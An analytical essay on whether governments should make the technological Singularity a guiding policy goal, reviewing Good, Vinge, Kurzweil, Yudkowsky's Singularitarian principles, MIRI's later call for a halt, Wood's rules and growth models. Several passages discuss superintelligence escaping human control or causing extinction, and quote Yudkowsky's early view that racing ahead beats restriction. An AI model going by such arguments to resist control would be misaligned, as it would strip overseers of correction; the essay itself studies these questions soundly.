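# The Singularity as a guiding goal for national technology and economic policy

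## What it would mean for a government to aim at the Singularity

The technological singularity, or the Singularity, is a hypothetical point at which greater-than-human intelligence, or the technological growth it drives, changes society beyond reliable prediction. Mathematicians, computer scientists and science-fiction writers developed the idea in the second half of the twentieth century, mostly as a forecast. Some writers have since recommended that a country organise its research, industry and public finances around reaching it. The word has at least three meanings, which would lead a government to different policies, so judging the recommendation requires knowing which meaning is intended.

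Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any cognitive task a person can do. Experts do not agree on what would qualify, as Sexton (2025) concedes in *What is the Artificial Intelligence Singularity?*, a memo for the American think tank Third Way. Superintelligence is an intelligence far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, each round making the next faster or larger. In the usual story, AGI comes first, then an intelligence explosion, then superintelligence. Sexton expects the step from AGI to superintelligence to be quick, because a machine as clever as a person should know at least as well as a person how to improve itself. This prediction does not follow from the definitions, since a country could have AGI for decades without an explosion if each improvement turned out harder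 to find than the last.

### Three meanings and three targets

The oldest meaning comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, although he did not use the word "singularity". In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that could far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, in a passage that Vinge (1993) quotes at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, a condition that later writers often omit.

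A government that took its target from Good would want a machine that does AI research better than the people who do it now. That is a fairly narrow thing to aim at. It is also something officials could in principle check, as the journalist Harsh Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, remarks of recursive self-improvement, the present name for the loop: either a system is improving its own successor without human direction or it is not. (In practice machines may take over the research piecemeal, which would make the moment harder to spot.)

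Even with so narrow a target, a government could spend its money in very different ways. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three cases by how much of the supply chain must be part of the feedback loop. In a software explosion, better software alone is enough to keep progress accelerating. In an AI-technology explosion, AI must also improve chip technology, and in a full-stack explosion it must improve chip production as well. A government expecting a software explosion would fund researchers and computing time, while one expecting a full-stack explosion would need factories, where Forethought expects the longest delays. A government that took Good's proviso seriously would also have to fund research on control, because he did not recommend building a machine that nobody can control.

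Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the term "Singularity" in a 1993 paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He described it as a limit to prediction, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules." He reasoned by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, but people can run "what if" exercises in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that a mind that ran such exercises much faster still would outpace people roughly as people have outpaced other animals. He thought the Singularity required superhuman intelligence, and that without it there would only be a glut of technology that society never properly absorbed.

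Vinge was open to several routes to the Singularity. Computers might become superhuman, large networks together with their users might, people might merge so closely with their machines that the pair counts as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. A government following Vinge would therefore support a wider range of work than one following Good. Vinge suspected that amplifying human intelligence would be easier than building artificial intelligence, and the projects he listed included mixed human and computer chess teams, software that makes a group more effective than its members, and direct connections between nerves and silicon. He did not want this work to take funding from AI research.

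If the world after Vinge's Singularity cannot be predicted, a government aiming at it cannot describe the outcome it is spending money on, or compare that outcome with others. It can still influence how the Singularity is approached. Vinge believed that governments could not stop the Singularity even if all of them feared it, because every advance in automation gives too large a competitive advantage. He still thought people had some freedom to set the initial conditions, and he compared this to starting an avalanche, where it may be far from clear which nudge is the right one.

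The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea. *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005), describes the Singularity as a period, rather than an event, in which technological change is so fast and its effects so deep that human life changes irreversibly. In his account, the period ends with people merging with their technology. Growth stays finite throughout but looks vertical to an unenhanced human. Kurzweil assumed that the rate of progress doubles every decade, and estimated that the twenty-first century would see about twenty thousand years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Ten years at twice the 2000 rate, ten at four times, and so on up to ten at 1,024 times add up to 20,460 years. This count is generous because it applies the rate reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade. A smooth doubling gives about 14,800 years.

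Nobody could work out from that sum the year in which the Singularity begins. An exponential curve has the same shape throughout, and the "knee" where Kurzweil says the trend becomes noticeable moves when the scale of the graph changes. A government that adopted his target would be pursuing a rate of change across computing, biology and nanotechnology, along with the joining of brains to machines. It would have no single machine to build and no obvious point at which to stop. *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil's 2024 sequel, keeps the date of about 2045 and reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005. He credits this to a "law of accelerating returns", by which each advance makes the next one easier to design. If he is right, it is unclear how much is left for a government to do.

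Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), thought that the modest versions of Kurzweil's, Vinge's and Good's ideas about the Singularity support one another, but that the strong versions contradict one another. Extending today's computing trends to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts Vinge's claim that nobody can predict what such minds will do. It also contradicts the strong form of Good's claim, because a real intelligence explosion would break the trend. A planning ministry therefore cannot consistently use Kurzweil's curve to set a date, Good's machine to promise benefits, and Vinge's claim to excuse vague plans.

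Usage has loosened further in 2026. Shivam reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast in July that "we are now, like, in the singularity", while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had spoken in May only of its foothills. In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told economists and officials at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) that it had begun; Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*, calls the present its early stages. Shivam also points out that Altman was more careful in a 2025 essay, which described a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement and distinguished this from a system that updates its own code autonomously. If one accepts the looser usage, a government cannot aim to reach the Singularity, because it has already begun. A government can still try to speed it up, slow it down or steer it, which are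 different policies.

### What makes a goal a guiding one

A guiding goal is one that a government uses to rank its other aims and settle conflicts between them. Suppose a finance ministry has money for a national computing centre or for hospital repairs, but not both. Ordinarily ministers bargain, and the outcome depends on the state of the hospitals, the strength of the lobbies and the date of the next election. If the Singularity is the guiding goal, the ministry should fund whichever does more to bring about a good Singularity, which could still be the hospitals.

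A constitution can set limits that no guiding goal may breach, and a sensible government would keep them. But the goal must sometimes prevail over things that voters would otherwise put first, or it is only a slogan. A government's speeches are therefore poor evidence of its guiding goal compared with what it gives up to pursue it.

Forecasts, contingency plans, growth targets and single large programmes can resemble a guiding goal, but they are different things. A forecast is a belief about what will happen, and officials can believe that the Singularity is coming while dreading it. A contingency plan sets out what to do if it comes, and would be just as useful to a government that hoped it never would. A growth target sets a figure for output, regardless of what is produced. A single large programme has its own goal and often a lot of money, but it competes with the rest of the budget and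 does not determine how the rest is spent.

One way to tell these apart is to imagine that officials learn for certain that no Singularity can happen this century. Forecasters would correct their forecast, and officials would shelve the contingency plan. The growth target would stay the same. A large AI programme would lose its most ambitious purpose and perhaps part of its funding. A government that had made the Singularity its guiding goal would have to rethink its whole order of priorities.

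### Five cases

None of the following passes the test as it stands, though some come closer than others.

A target of 3% annual growth could be a guiding goal if a government subordinated its other aims to it, but the goal would be growth rather than the Singularity. An economy can reach 3% through house-building, immigration or longer working hours, none of which requires greater-than-human intelligence. At that rate output doubles in a little over 23 years, which is fast for a rich country but well within what economists know how to analyse.

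The Apollo programme had a clear goal, to land people on the Moon and bring them home before the 1960s were out, and the United States spent heavily on it. Officials used that goal to settle arguments within the space programme, but not to decide what the country should do about schools, civil rights or health insurance for the old. So a programme's size doesn't show that its goal guides national policy. A government could fund an "Apollo project for AGI" and leave its other priorities as they were.

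*A plan to prepare for AGI.* Jack Clark gave the kind of advice behind such a plan in his IMF lecture. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026), he urged governments to prepare for the next phase of AI before an obvious crisis forces them to, and said they had a small number of years to act. A government could follow this advice while hoping that AGI arrives slowly or never, so it is contingency planning. But preparing for AGI can be hard to separate from aiming at it, because Clark also said that the world needs infrastructure for far more computing, and building that may bring AGI closer. The test is whether the government would still want the infrastructure if it had no such effect.

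*A drive to lead other countries in AGI.* This is the hardest of the five to distinguish from a policy of reaching the Singularity, since both can produce the same laboratories, power stations and subsidies. But the goals differ. Leadership is relative, so a country can hold it by slowing its rivals down, or in a world where everybody moves slowly. A government devoted to the Singularity would have no reason to mind if a friendly foreign laboratory got there first and did it well. Sexton's memo shows the difference. It argues that superintelligence is risky and that letting China build it first is riskier, and it recommends that American lawmakers advance AI development, protect people from its harms and put it to practical use. It does not rank these aims for cases where they conflict, which a guiding goal would have to do.

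Legislators can vote for a safety law for AI developers because they want the Singularity to go well, because they want to delay it, or because they think the idea is nonsense and are worried about fraud. The law may be the same in each case. It would serve a guiding goal only if legislators already had that goal and were using the law to set what Vinge calls the initial conditions.

### The argument in four premises

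The closest thing to a guiding goal in the early literature is the first sentence of Good's paper: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." If survival depends on building such a machine, very little can take priority over it. But that sentence alone doesn't justify reorganising a state. The fuller argument that follows is reconstructed from claims that different writers make separately, and a writer who holds one of them may not hold the rest.

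1. People can reach the Singularity within a period that policy can plan for.
2. Reaching it is better than the alternatives.
3. State action can hasten it or improve it.
4. Aiming at it directly does better than pursuing ordinary public goals.

The goal is pointless unless premise 1 is true. A government can plan over roughly the working life of a power station. It can do little about an event three centuries away and nothing about an impossible one. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also wrote that the Singularity might never come if single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, because the hardware of the day could then be ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain.

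Premise 2 is the value judgement, and without it a forecast of the Singularity gives no reason to help bring it about. "The alternatives" must include a later Singularity, a more cautious one, and none at all. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, James Barrat quotes part of a 1998 biographical note in which Good, writing in the third person, suspected that "survival" in his famous sentence should now read "extinction". Good thought international competition would keep people from preventing the machines from taking over. He still believed the machine would come but no longer thought anyone should want it, so a person can accept premise 1 and reject premise 2.

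However welcome the Singularity might be, policy can contribute only if governments can affect when it arrives or what form it takes, which is why premise 3 is needed. The two halves of that premise, timing and form, can conflict, because measures that improve the outcome, such as testing or research on control, may also delay it. Vinge accepted a version of the second half but denied that governments could prevent the event. The Singularitarians, who think that creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and work towards it, need somebody to be able to affect its timing or form, though not necessarily the state.

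Premise 4 is the step from supporting a technology to making it a guiding goal, and writers on the Singularity seldom state it. Even if the other three premises are true, a government might still do best by funding science, educating its people, keeping the peace and letting the Singularity result from that. Officials can also usually tell whether they are meeting ordinary goals like these, and can change course if they are not. A defender of premise 4 has to show that a country gets more of what people value, after accounting for what it gives up, by putting the Singularity first than by treating advanced AI as one good project among many.

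The argument also needs "the Singularity" to mean the same thing in all four premises. Premise 1 is easiest to believe in the loose sense in which Altman says the Singularity has already happened. Much of premise 2's appeal comes from the long lives and enlarged minds of Kurzweil's merger. Premise 3 looks most plausible for Good's loop, where a state can at least pay for computers and researchers. Switching between these senses can make each premise sound reasonable without defending all four for the same event.

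## What Singularitarians say reaching the Singularity requires

Around 2000, a small movement began to treat the Singularity as a goal. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wrote about what he thought reaching it required, including a chapter of policy advice. He accepted premises 1 and 2 with few reservations. On premise 3, he believed that people could hasten or improve the Singularity, but he mostly wanted governments to stay out of it. He has since reversed many of these views, and the institute he founded now asks governments to stop the work it once tried to speed up.

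### From believers to activists

The word "Singularitarian" is older than the movement. The Extropy Institute's *Lexicon of Terms* (2003) credits it to Mark Plus (real name Mark Potts) in 1991 and defines it as "one who believes the concept of a Singularity". Plus belonged to the Extropians, who hoped to use technology to overcome ageing, death and other biological limits. His definition required only belief, so it included people who did nothing to bring the Singularity about and people who dreaded it.

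In a remark quoted on the Alignment Forum, Yudkowsky recalls that he asked Plus for ownership of the term "Singularitarian" when he decided to build a movement, and that Plus granted it. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000, revised April 2001) then made working towards the Singularity part of the definition, so approving of it was no longer enough. In 2000 Yudkowsky also founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), to accelerate the development of AI.

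Use of the word "Singularitarian" later loosened again. LessWrong's *Singularitarianism* (2013), an entry in an online discussion forum's wiki, notes that some people apply the word to anyone who predicts a Singularity. Kurzweil, who titled a chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* "Ich bin ein Singularitarian", uses it for anyone who understands the Singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life. Yudkowsky suggested, perhaps as a joke, that the original activists rename themselves "Elder Singularitarians".

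### What the principles ask for

Yudkowsky made four principles part of the definition: Singularity, Activism, Ultratechnology and Globalism.

The principle of Singularity concerns what a person thinks will happen. Yudkowsky held that differences in these expectations should hardly affect what anyone does. Someone who expects only very fast economic growth and an end to poverty should divide her efforts in about the same way as someone who expects the planet's mass to become computers. That may be right for a volunteer deciding how many evenings to give, but a ministry's choice between laboratories and factories depends on which Singularity it expects.

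Activism means treating the Singularity as a major goal and making new plans because of it. Yudkowsky put rough numbers on this: 25% for helping when a chance comes along, 50% for looking for chances, and 80% for full-scale planning and creating them. This is close to a guiding goal for one person. But a government that adopted such a goal would be giving up things that belong to its citizens, whereas a person can give up a career for a cause without asking anybody.

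Yudkowsky used "Ultratechnology" to mean that the Singularity is a natural event that people bring about through technology. He wanted to keep religious readings of the Singularity out of the engineering. Greater-than-human intelligence also has to involve better hardware, such as an AI, an altered brain or a brain-computer link, so a wiser philosophy does not count. This implies, although he does not discuss it, that a country could greatly improve its people's abilities through schooling and nutrition without getting closer to the Singularity, except by training the engineers.

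Globalism is the principle that poses a problem for a national goal. Someone who wants to become superhuman and leave everyone else behind is not a Singularitarian, however hard they work at it, and neither is someone who would consider it a failure if somebody else brought about the Singularity. Yudkowsky compared the word with "libertarian", arguing that people who want liberty only for themselves could just as well support a dictatorship. He did not require altruism. Singularitarians may want to become gods if they think everyone else can too, and may even expect extinction, as long as they expect to die in it themselves.

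A government that would regard a foreign success as a defeat fails this test, however much it spends. A government could pass by paying for research at home and welcoming success anywhere, but it would then have to justify paying at all. If the Singularity reaches everyone alike, a country with 4% of the world's people bears the whole cost of its programme and receives 4% of the benefit. The programme is worth it to that country only if the benefit to the world exceeds 25 times the cost. Singularitarians would say that it exceeds this many times over, and on their assumptions it does, but the country would do better still if a neighbour paid. A government would normally persuade taxpayers by promising them an advantage over foreigners, which Globalism rules out, so the principle suits an international project better than a national one.

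Yudkowsky was confident that no group could keep the Singularity to itself, because the forces involved would be too large for differences between people to matter. He allowed that other Singularitarians might interpret the facts differently, and some do. The futurist David Wood, in Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*, expects that the first military power to exploit AGI could probably force the others to surrender. If Wood is right, it is hard to imagine a government agreeing to Globalism, since it would have to accept a foreign success that may end its independence.

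The remaining principles are descriptive, so a person can reject them and still be a Singularitarian. Solidarity, Independence and Nonsuppression bear most on policy.

Under Solidarity, Yudkowsky argued that humanity's best chance of survival was to create the Singularity as fast as possible. He held that people cannot go on for ever with minds like their present ones. Sooner or later, he argued, somebody will create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and a superintelligence can at least have a conscience. Delay would leave that choice unchanged while people died of old age, and enforcing the delay would take coercion, which would push the work towards rogue states and terrorists. He added that even a superintelligence certain to exterminate humanity might be a goal worth sharing, a view few electorates would accept, because dying to create something better seemed less pointless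 than dying of old age or in a nanotechnological war.

The argument is weakest where it moves from "sooner or later" to "as fast as possible". Something unavoidable over a thousand years could still go better in fifty years than in five. Yudkowsky's case for hurry therefore depends on two factual claims: that a superweapon is likely to arrive first if people wait, and that restrictions would mainly leave the technology to worse people.

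Independence means treating the Singularity as a personal goal. A Singularitarian needs no one's permission to pursue it, and would carry on even if all the others died. Yudkowsky traced this attitude to the movement's antiauthoritarian roots, and called an organisation "a common delusion distributed across a thousand minds". This distrust of organisations fits poorly with putting a government ministry in charge of the effort.

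Nonsuppression is a rule against trying to stop technologies that one dislikes. Yudkowsky applied it even to nanotechnology, the manufacture of machines at molecular scale. He thought it would inevitably lead to a short war across the whole planet, but still opposed banning or regulating it. He argued that for every person who loves one technology and fears another, there is probably someone with the opposite preferences, and if each tries to ban what the other loves, both lose. A ban in the democracies would also leave development to rogue states, and regulating nanotechnology would lead legislators to regulate AI. Finally, he did not trust anyone, including himself, to know which technologies people could do without, since nanotechnology might turn out to be necessary for building AI. He made an exception for proliferation. He thought governments were right to stop nuclear weapons from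 spreading, although refusing to develop them in the 1940s would have been suicidal.

### Which danger to face first

Yudkowsky (2001) turned these attitudes into policy advice in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. He used "Friendly AI" to mean an AI whose actions people would recognise as benevolent, and which would keep wanting to act that way as it rewrote itself. Most of the work is about designing one, but the sixth chapter discusses what society should do in the meantime.

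The chapter starts from existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. AI and other technologies both carry this risk, so avoiding one danger may expose people to a worse one. In Yudkowsky's example, people can accept a 20% existential risk or try a plan with a 5% chance of eliminating the risk and a 95% chance of raising it to 90%. The plan's total risk is 85.5%, but he expected frightened people to prefer it because it offers some chance of no risk at all.

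His figures also imply that trying to avoid the risk is better than accepting it only if the attempt succeeds more than about 78% of the time, though he does not calculate this threshold. The threshold falls as the risk of going ahead rises, and reaches zero when going ahead is as dangerous as trying to stop and failing.

Yudkowsky thought AI intrinsically safer than nanotechnology but called this "logically beside the point". The important question was which success would do more to reduce the other danger. A Friendly AI could work on defences against nanotechnological weapons and refuse to design the weapons, while safe nanotechnology would do less to make AI safe. For example, if humanity has a 70% chance of surviving each technology and neither affects the other, it has a 49% chance of surviving both, whichever comes first. If a Friendly AI raises the chance of surviving nanotechnology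 to 95%, facing AI first raises the chance of surviving both to 66.5%.

The logic is sound but incomplete, because it leaves out time. If people spent thirty years coping with nanotechnology, they could also spend those years learning to make AI safe. The argument also depends on how close the rival danger is. Yudkowsky wrote in the *Principles* that nanotechnology set a "deadline" for AI research, but 25 years later nobody has built the self-replicating machines he had in mind. A defender of haste could cite engineered pandemics instead, but would then have to show that advanced AI reduces that danger by more than it adds.

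### Why more computing power makes things worse

Yudkowsky argued that the intelligence a team needs to build an AI falls as computers improve. He placed this requirement far above human levels in 2001, and expected AI to arrive when it fell to the level of the smartest AI project. People usually picture AI arriving when computing power matches that of a human brain instead.

The difficulty of making an AI Friendly does not fall in the same way, because it depends on understanding rather than on speed. At first, anybody clever enough to build an AI would probably be clever enough to make it Friendly. Later, a merely competent programmer could build one. With a single computer a thousand times as powerful as a brain, or a network a million times as powerful, someone might create one by accident. Yudkowsky concluded that people should build a Friendly AI soon after it becomes computationally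 feasible to build any AI. He expected a careful team to lose little time, because he estimated that making the AI Friendly would take at most a tenth as many programming hours as the rest of the work.

One gap in this argument is that waiting could help even if faster computers do nothing for friendliness, because people can study the theory in the meantime. Yudkowsky would answer that computers also improve each year, which makes it easier for careless teams to build an AI. Whether the theory or the computers advance faster is a factual question, and a state could influence the outcome by funding the theory or restricting the computers.

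AI has also developed in the way Yudkowsky considered more dangerous. His optimism did not extend to a world with very abundant computing power, where people could find a working system by "directed evolution" instead of designing it. Friendliness would then be harder and could take up most of the programmers' effort, so a project that skipped it would win. He thought humanity might survive competition among ten first-rank projects, "but not a hundred". AI companies now train their systems by gradient descent, which adjusts billions of numbers automatically until the output improves. Like directed evolution, this method lets abundant computing power replace design, and nobody plans the resulting machinery piece by piece. Leadership in the field has also come to depend heavily on money for chips. Yudkowsky's chapter argues that if funding matters more than the researchers' intelligence, safety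 depends on how widely AI developers know and accept a workable theory of friendliness. By his own reasoning, the case for building AI as early as possible is therefore much weaker than it looked in 2001.

### What governments should leave alone

The chapter marks regulation as a negative. Yudkowsky thought people's main protection was that the brightest researchers would run the most advanced projects and would be the most likely to get friendliness right. He expected regulation to replace their judgement with whatever seemed plausible to a committee. Every proposal he had heard was for an unbreakable restraint modelled on Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. He believed such restraints would fail because they are designed for a mind that wants to rebel. He also thought political influence would slow the theory's development.

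He also did not believe that anyone could write a law that would guarantee a Friendly AI if followed and let a court verify that it had been followed. Guidelines for nanotechnology could require a self-replicating device to encrypt its blueprint, so that copying errors would scramble it, and an inspector could check this fairly easily. But he thought friendliness required programmers to be honest with themselves about their own motives, which an inspector could not see. He compared a law requiring such honesty to one requiring well-organised code, because programmers who don't understand the idea will write code that only looks organised.

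This is a very high standard. Building codes prevent many collapses without guaranteeing that any building will stand, and a rule that makes developers test their systems or report accidents could also be useful without guaranteeing anything. Yudkowsky also conceded that a review board would do some good if at least one leading project was less competent than the board. He treated this as a minor exception, and with two or three projects it may be. But suppose each leading project has an independent 10% chance of being less competent than the board. With ten projects, the chance that at least one falls short is about 65%, and with a hundred it is close to certainty. If one badly made superintelligence is enough for disaster, the weakest project is the one that matters, and the exception covers most of the cases worth worrying about. Yudkowsky's reply was that the board would impose its mistakes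 on the good projects too.

Relinquishment, a decision not to develop a technology, also gets a minus sign. The computer scientist Bill Joy had proposed it in 2000, writing repeatedly of what "we" must give up. Yudkowsky answered that no such "we" exists, and that if humanity could agree not to build AI, it could more easily agree to end world hunger. Even if the United States and most other countries banned AI, he argued, computing power would keep growing and would bring AI within reach of countries outside the ban, then smaller factions, and eventually a lone hacker in a basement. He challenged anyone who disagreed to start with worldwide relinquishment of nuclear weapons, which have few civilian uses.

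He argued that a failed attempt at relinquishment would do harm by breaking up the open academic discussion that spread ideas about friendliness, and by leaving people who cared less about those ideas in the lead. He thought advocates of relinquishment would be unlikely to notice this because they had flinched from the danger and had not planned for failure.

The nuclear comparison is less one-sided than he made it. No government has brought about worldwide disarmament, but many decades after the physics became public, only nine countries have nuclear weapons. He recognised that this kind of control is possible when he made an exception for proliferation. He would say that AI is different because one superintelligence could transform everything, so limiting the number of builders only postpones the event. But a postponement is valuable to someone who needs more time to learn how to build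 one safely.

### Selective support

Selective support is the only policy that promotes a technology. It means speeding up a preferred technology to change the order in which technologies arrive, without banning the others. Yudkowsky favoured it because a ban achieves nothing until its supporters have enough political power to pass and enforce it, while support has an effect from the first donation and grows with each new supporter. His institute practised it by running its own Friendly AI project, developing the theory and trying to win over other AI projects.

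This is the easiest of his recommendations for a government to adopt, since governments routinely fund research. But he did not ask governments to fund it. He addressed "interested parties", who could make independent efforts or support the institute, so the state has almost no role in his chapter on policy except to hold back.

Supporting a technology has limits that matter more for a state than for a donor. Support cannot slow any technology down, and a state's money for Friendly AI may also speed up unfriendly AI if both use the same discoveries. Yudkowsky liked how easy it is to support a technology, but companies that care only about capability can do it too, so the technologies with larger budgets will tend to arrive first.

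### Kurzweil's trend and Wood's rules

Kurzweil's account requires hardly any of this, because an exponential trend drives most of the progress toward the Singularity. In *Reinventing Humanity*, Kurzweil (2006) says people fail to see the Singularity coming because they expect progress to add a constant (10 + 10 + 10 = 30), when it multiplies by a constant (10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000). *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes his law of accelerating returns as a claim that the Singularity is both inevitable and near.

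In 2001, Yudkowsky relied on the same growth in computing, but only to set a deadline. He thought people still had to do the work and could do it badly. He did not think the Singularity was destiny, his term for anything bound to happen regardless of what people do.

A finance ministry cannot tell from a trend what would happen without its money. The computing trend already includes the effects of decades of public spending on research and military electronics. Its past steadiness is therefore no evidence that it would continue if governments withdrew, or that it would speed up if they doubled their spending.

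Wood worries that too few people are paying attention to the Singularity, and he expects a bad result if they neglect it. In Transpolitica's *The Singularity Principles*, he defines it as the emergence of AGI together with the resulting transformation of human life. He calls himself a singularitarian, meaning someone who thinks that AGI is possible, could arrive within a few decades, would be very hard to control, and could turn out dreadful or wonderful. A person could believe all of that and still want nobody to build AGI. Wood's definition of a singularitarian is closer to Mark Plus's than to Yudkowsky's.

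Wood also gives governments far more to do. Transpolitica's *The principles in depth* groups his recommendations into four areas: analysing where a technology may lead, choosing desirable characteristics for it, making sure people develop it responsibly, and updating and enforcing the rules themselves. Under the plan in Transpolitica's *To AGI or not AGI?*, some countries would adopt the rules first and impose economic sanctions on outsiders whose projects broke them, until the whole world had joined. These "framework conditions" would permit AGI but forbid dangerous shortcuts, and he thinks countries would accept them more readily than a ban.

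Wood does not object in principle to a ban on AGI. He thinks the world might agree to one given a compelling case, especially if narrower AI turned out to be enough for problems like cancer and climate change. But he thinks a ban would be difficult because nobody knows where AI ends and AGI begins. In 2021 four researchers at DeepMind conjectured that learning to maximise reward could be enough to produce general intelligence. Wood calls this a minority view, but if it might be right, a safe ban would have to restrict enlarging existing systems, and he thinks it extremely unlikely that every such project could be stopped.

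Wood's practical proposal is to require that the effort and resources put into making AI more capable be matched by those put into making it safe and beneficial. This amounts to selective support with the force of law, and it avoids one of Yudkowsky's objections, since an inspector would examine accounts rather than judge whether a mind is friendly. But companies could easily arrange their accounts to comply. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, can make it both safer and more useful, so a company could enter the cost under either heading. Wood presents the rule as an alternative to slowing AGI down, but it could still have that effect, because a company that spends $100 million on capabilities and cannot raise more would have to move $50 million to safety.

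### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky had once been sure that a superintelligent mind would also be ethical, but he gave up this view in stages. Within about eight months of founding the institute, he had begun to worry that high intelligence does not automatically bring benevolence. In the 2001 revision of the *Principles*, he still thought it "probably true" that superintelligence would be super-ethical, but no longer knew whether its ethics would look like kindness or love. LessWrong's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* (2020) dates the wider change to roughly 2000 to 2003 and lists his later posts about it, such as "The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth". *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) was already updating his account of what Friendliness should mean. In it, he joked that the new version would last until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight, and then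 noted that the insight had taken two days.

From 2005 the institute concentrated on the risks of superintelligence. By 2023–24 it had concluded that the default result of further AI development is human extinction. In January 2024 it announced that it had shifted its priorities towards policy and public communication. It called for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand such systems substantially better and can secure them against misuse. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argues that building superintelligence with current methods would probably cause human extinction.

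Yudkowsky still holds premise 1, and he is alarmed because he thinks people can build superintelligence. He has abandoned premise 2 for any Singularity that people might reach soon with present methods, although MIRI's condition for ending the halt allows for a later, better one. He has also abandoned premise 3, since he no longer believes that hastening the Singularity improves it. He now wants governments to act, though he once wanted them out of the way.

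Several of the supporting claims were also dropped. Solidarity held that speed was the best route to survival, and Nonsuppression forbade the kind of restriction that MIRI now requests. According to the 2001 chapter, humanity lacked the unity to stop AI, and the leading researchers could be trusted to handle friendliness as a fairly small part of the job. MIRI still practices selective support by continuing some technical research, but the strategy's best-known practitioner evidently no longer thinks it is enough. Globalism has lasted best. Like the *Principles*, the title of the 2025 book implies that everyone will share one fate whoever builds the AI, although the predicted fate is different.

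Changing the risk estimates was enough to reverse his conclusion, without changing how the risks are compared. If the risk of going ahead is 90% instead of 20%, and the risk after a failed attempt to stop is 95%, the attempt is worthwhile if it has a better than 5% chance of success. Under the 2001 figures, it needed a 78% chance. People who think the risk of going ahead is nearer 20% can use the same calculation to defend his old conclusion, so most of the disagreement is about that estimate.

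They can also quote his old objections to relinquishment, which MIRI's proposal has to address. The lone hacker is less of a problem for now than he expected, because training the most capable systems takes large data centres of specialised chips, which inspectors can find more easily than a basement. But computers keep getting cheaper and methods more efficient, so the falling line of 2001 would keep falling during a halt. An agreement might hold for some years but become harder to enforce each year. Its value would depend on how much people learned about controlling superintelligence before the agreement failed.

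## Whether automated research could make economic growth explode

Economists have studied a narrower version of the loop that Good described, asking whether machines that do research could make a whole economy grow faster every year. A country could reach the Singularity in Vinge's sense without accelerating growth, since minds that nobody can predict need not raise measured output. But much of the practical appeal of premise 2 is the promise of enormous wealth, and growth is the part of that promise a treasury can measure.

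Research improves technology, better technology raises output, and a richer country can pay for more research. This loop has run throughout modern history without making growth accelerate for long. *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time* (Wynne and Derr, Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas) puts the growth of American GDP per head since 1870 at about 1.9% a year, even as electrification, the internal combustion engine and the computer spread. One reason growth has not kept accelerating is that research needs people, and a country that doubles its income does not double its population. If machines could do the research, a country could spend its extra output on more machine researchers, which would directly increase discovery.

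### The growth equation

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, reduce the loop to one equation. Let A be the level of technology, c a constant, and e a number that measures how strongly existing technology helps or hinders further progress. (They write it as φ, and it has nothing to do with the mathematical constant 2.718.) The amount of technology added each year is then

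dA/dt = cA^(1+e)

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, cA^e. As technology improves, growth therefore speeds up if e is above zero and slows down if e is below zero.

When e is 0, the growth rate stays constant, so technology that grows at 2% a year doubles every 35 years. When e is below 0, each advance makes the next proportional gain harder, and growth slows but never stops. With e = −0.5, growth of 2% falls to 1% after one century and to 0.5% after three centuries.

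When e is above 0, the growth rate climbs as technology improves, and technology becomes infinite after a finite number of years:

1/(e × initial growth rate)

The equation makes 1 divided by the growth rate fall by e every year, and growth becomes infinite when this number reaches zero. With e = 0.5, an economy growing at 2% starts at 50 and reaches zero in 100 years, while one growing at 10% starts at 10 and reaches zero in 20 years.

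The two examples lie on the same curve, because the economy that starts at 2% growth reaches 10% in year 80. Its growth rate is only 4% in year 50, so people living through the first half of the century would have little reason to expect the later acceleration. The rate reaches 20% in year 90 and 200% in year 99.

The date of the explosion is very sensitive to e, which nobody has measured for an economy where machines do the research. With e = 0.1, the explosion is still 500 years away for the 2% economy. But a positive e would make premise 3 more important, because a modest push from the state would have a large effect. With e = 0.5, raising growth from 2% to 2.5% brings the date forward by 20 years. If e is zero or negative, the same push makes the country richer but does not cause an explosion.

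No economy would reach the date, because infinite output would need infinite energy and materials, and some experiments cannot be hurried. In the example, technology is at 10,000 times its starting level in year 99 and would have to become infinite within the next twelve months. The equation presumably stops describing the world before then. Nobody can tell from the equation whether that happens when growth reaches 4% or 40%, and the difference matters far more to a government than the date does.

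Aghion, Jones and Jones also describe a milder explosion, in which the growth rate rises without limit but output stays finite at every date. This could happen if machines took over all production of goods while invention continued at its usual pace. They read Kurzweil as predicting this milder kind and Vinge as predicting the kind in which output becomes infinite in finite time.

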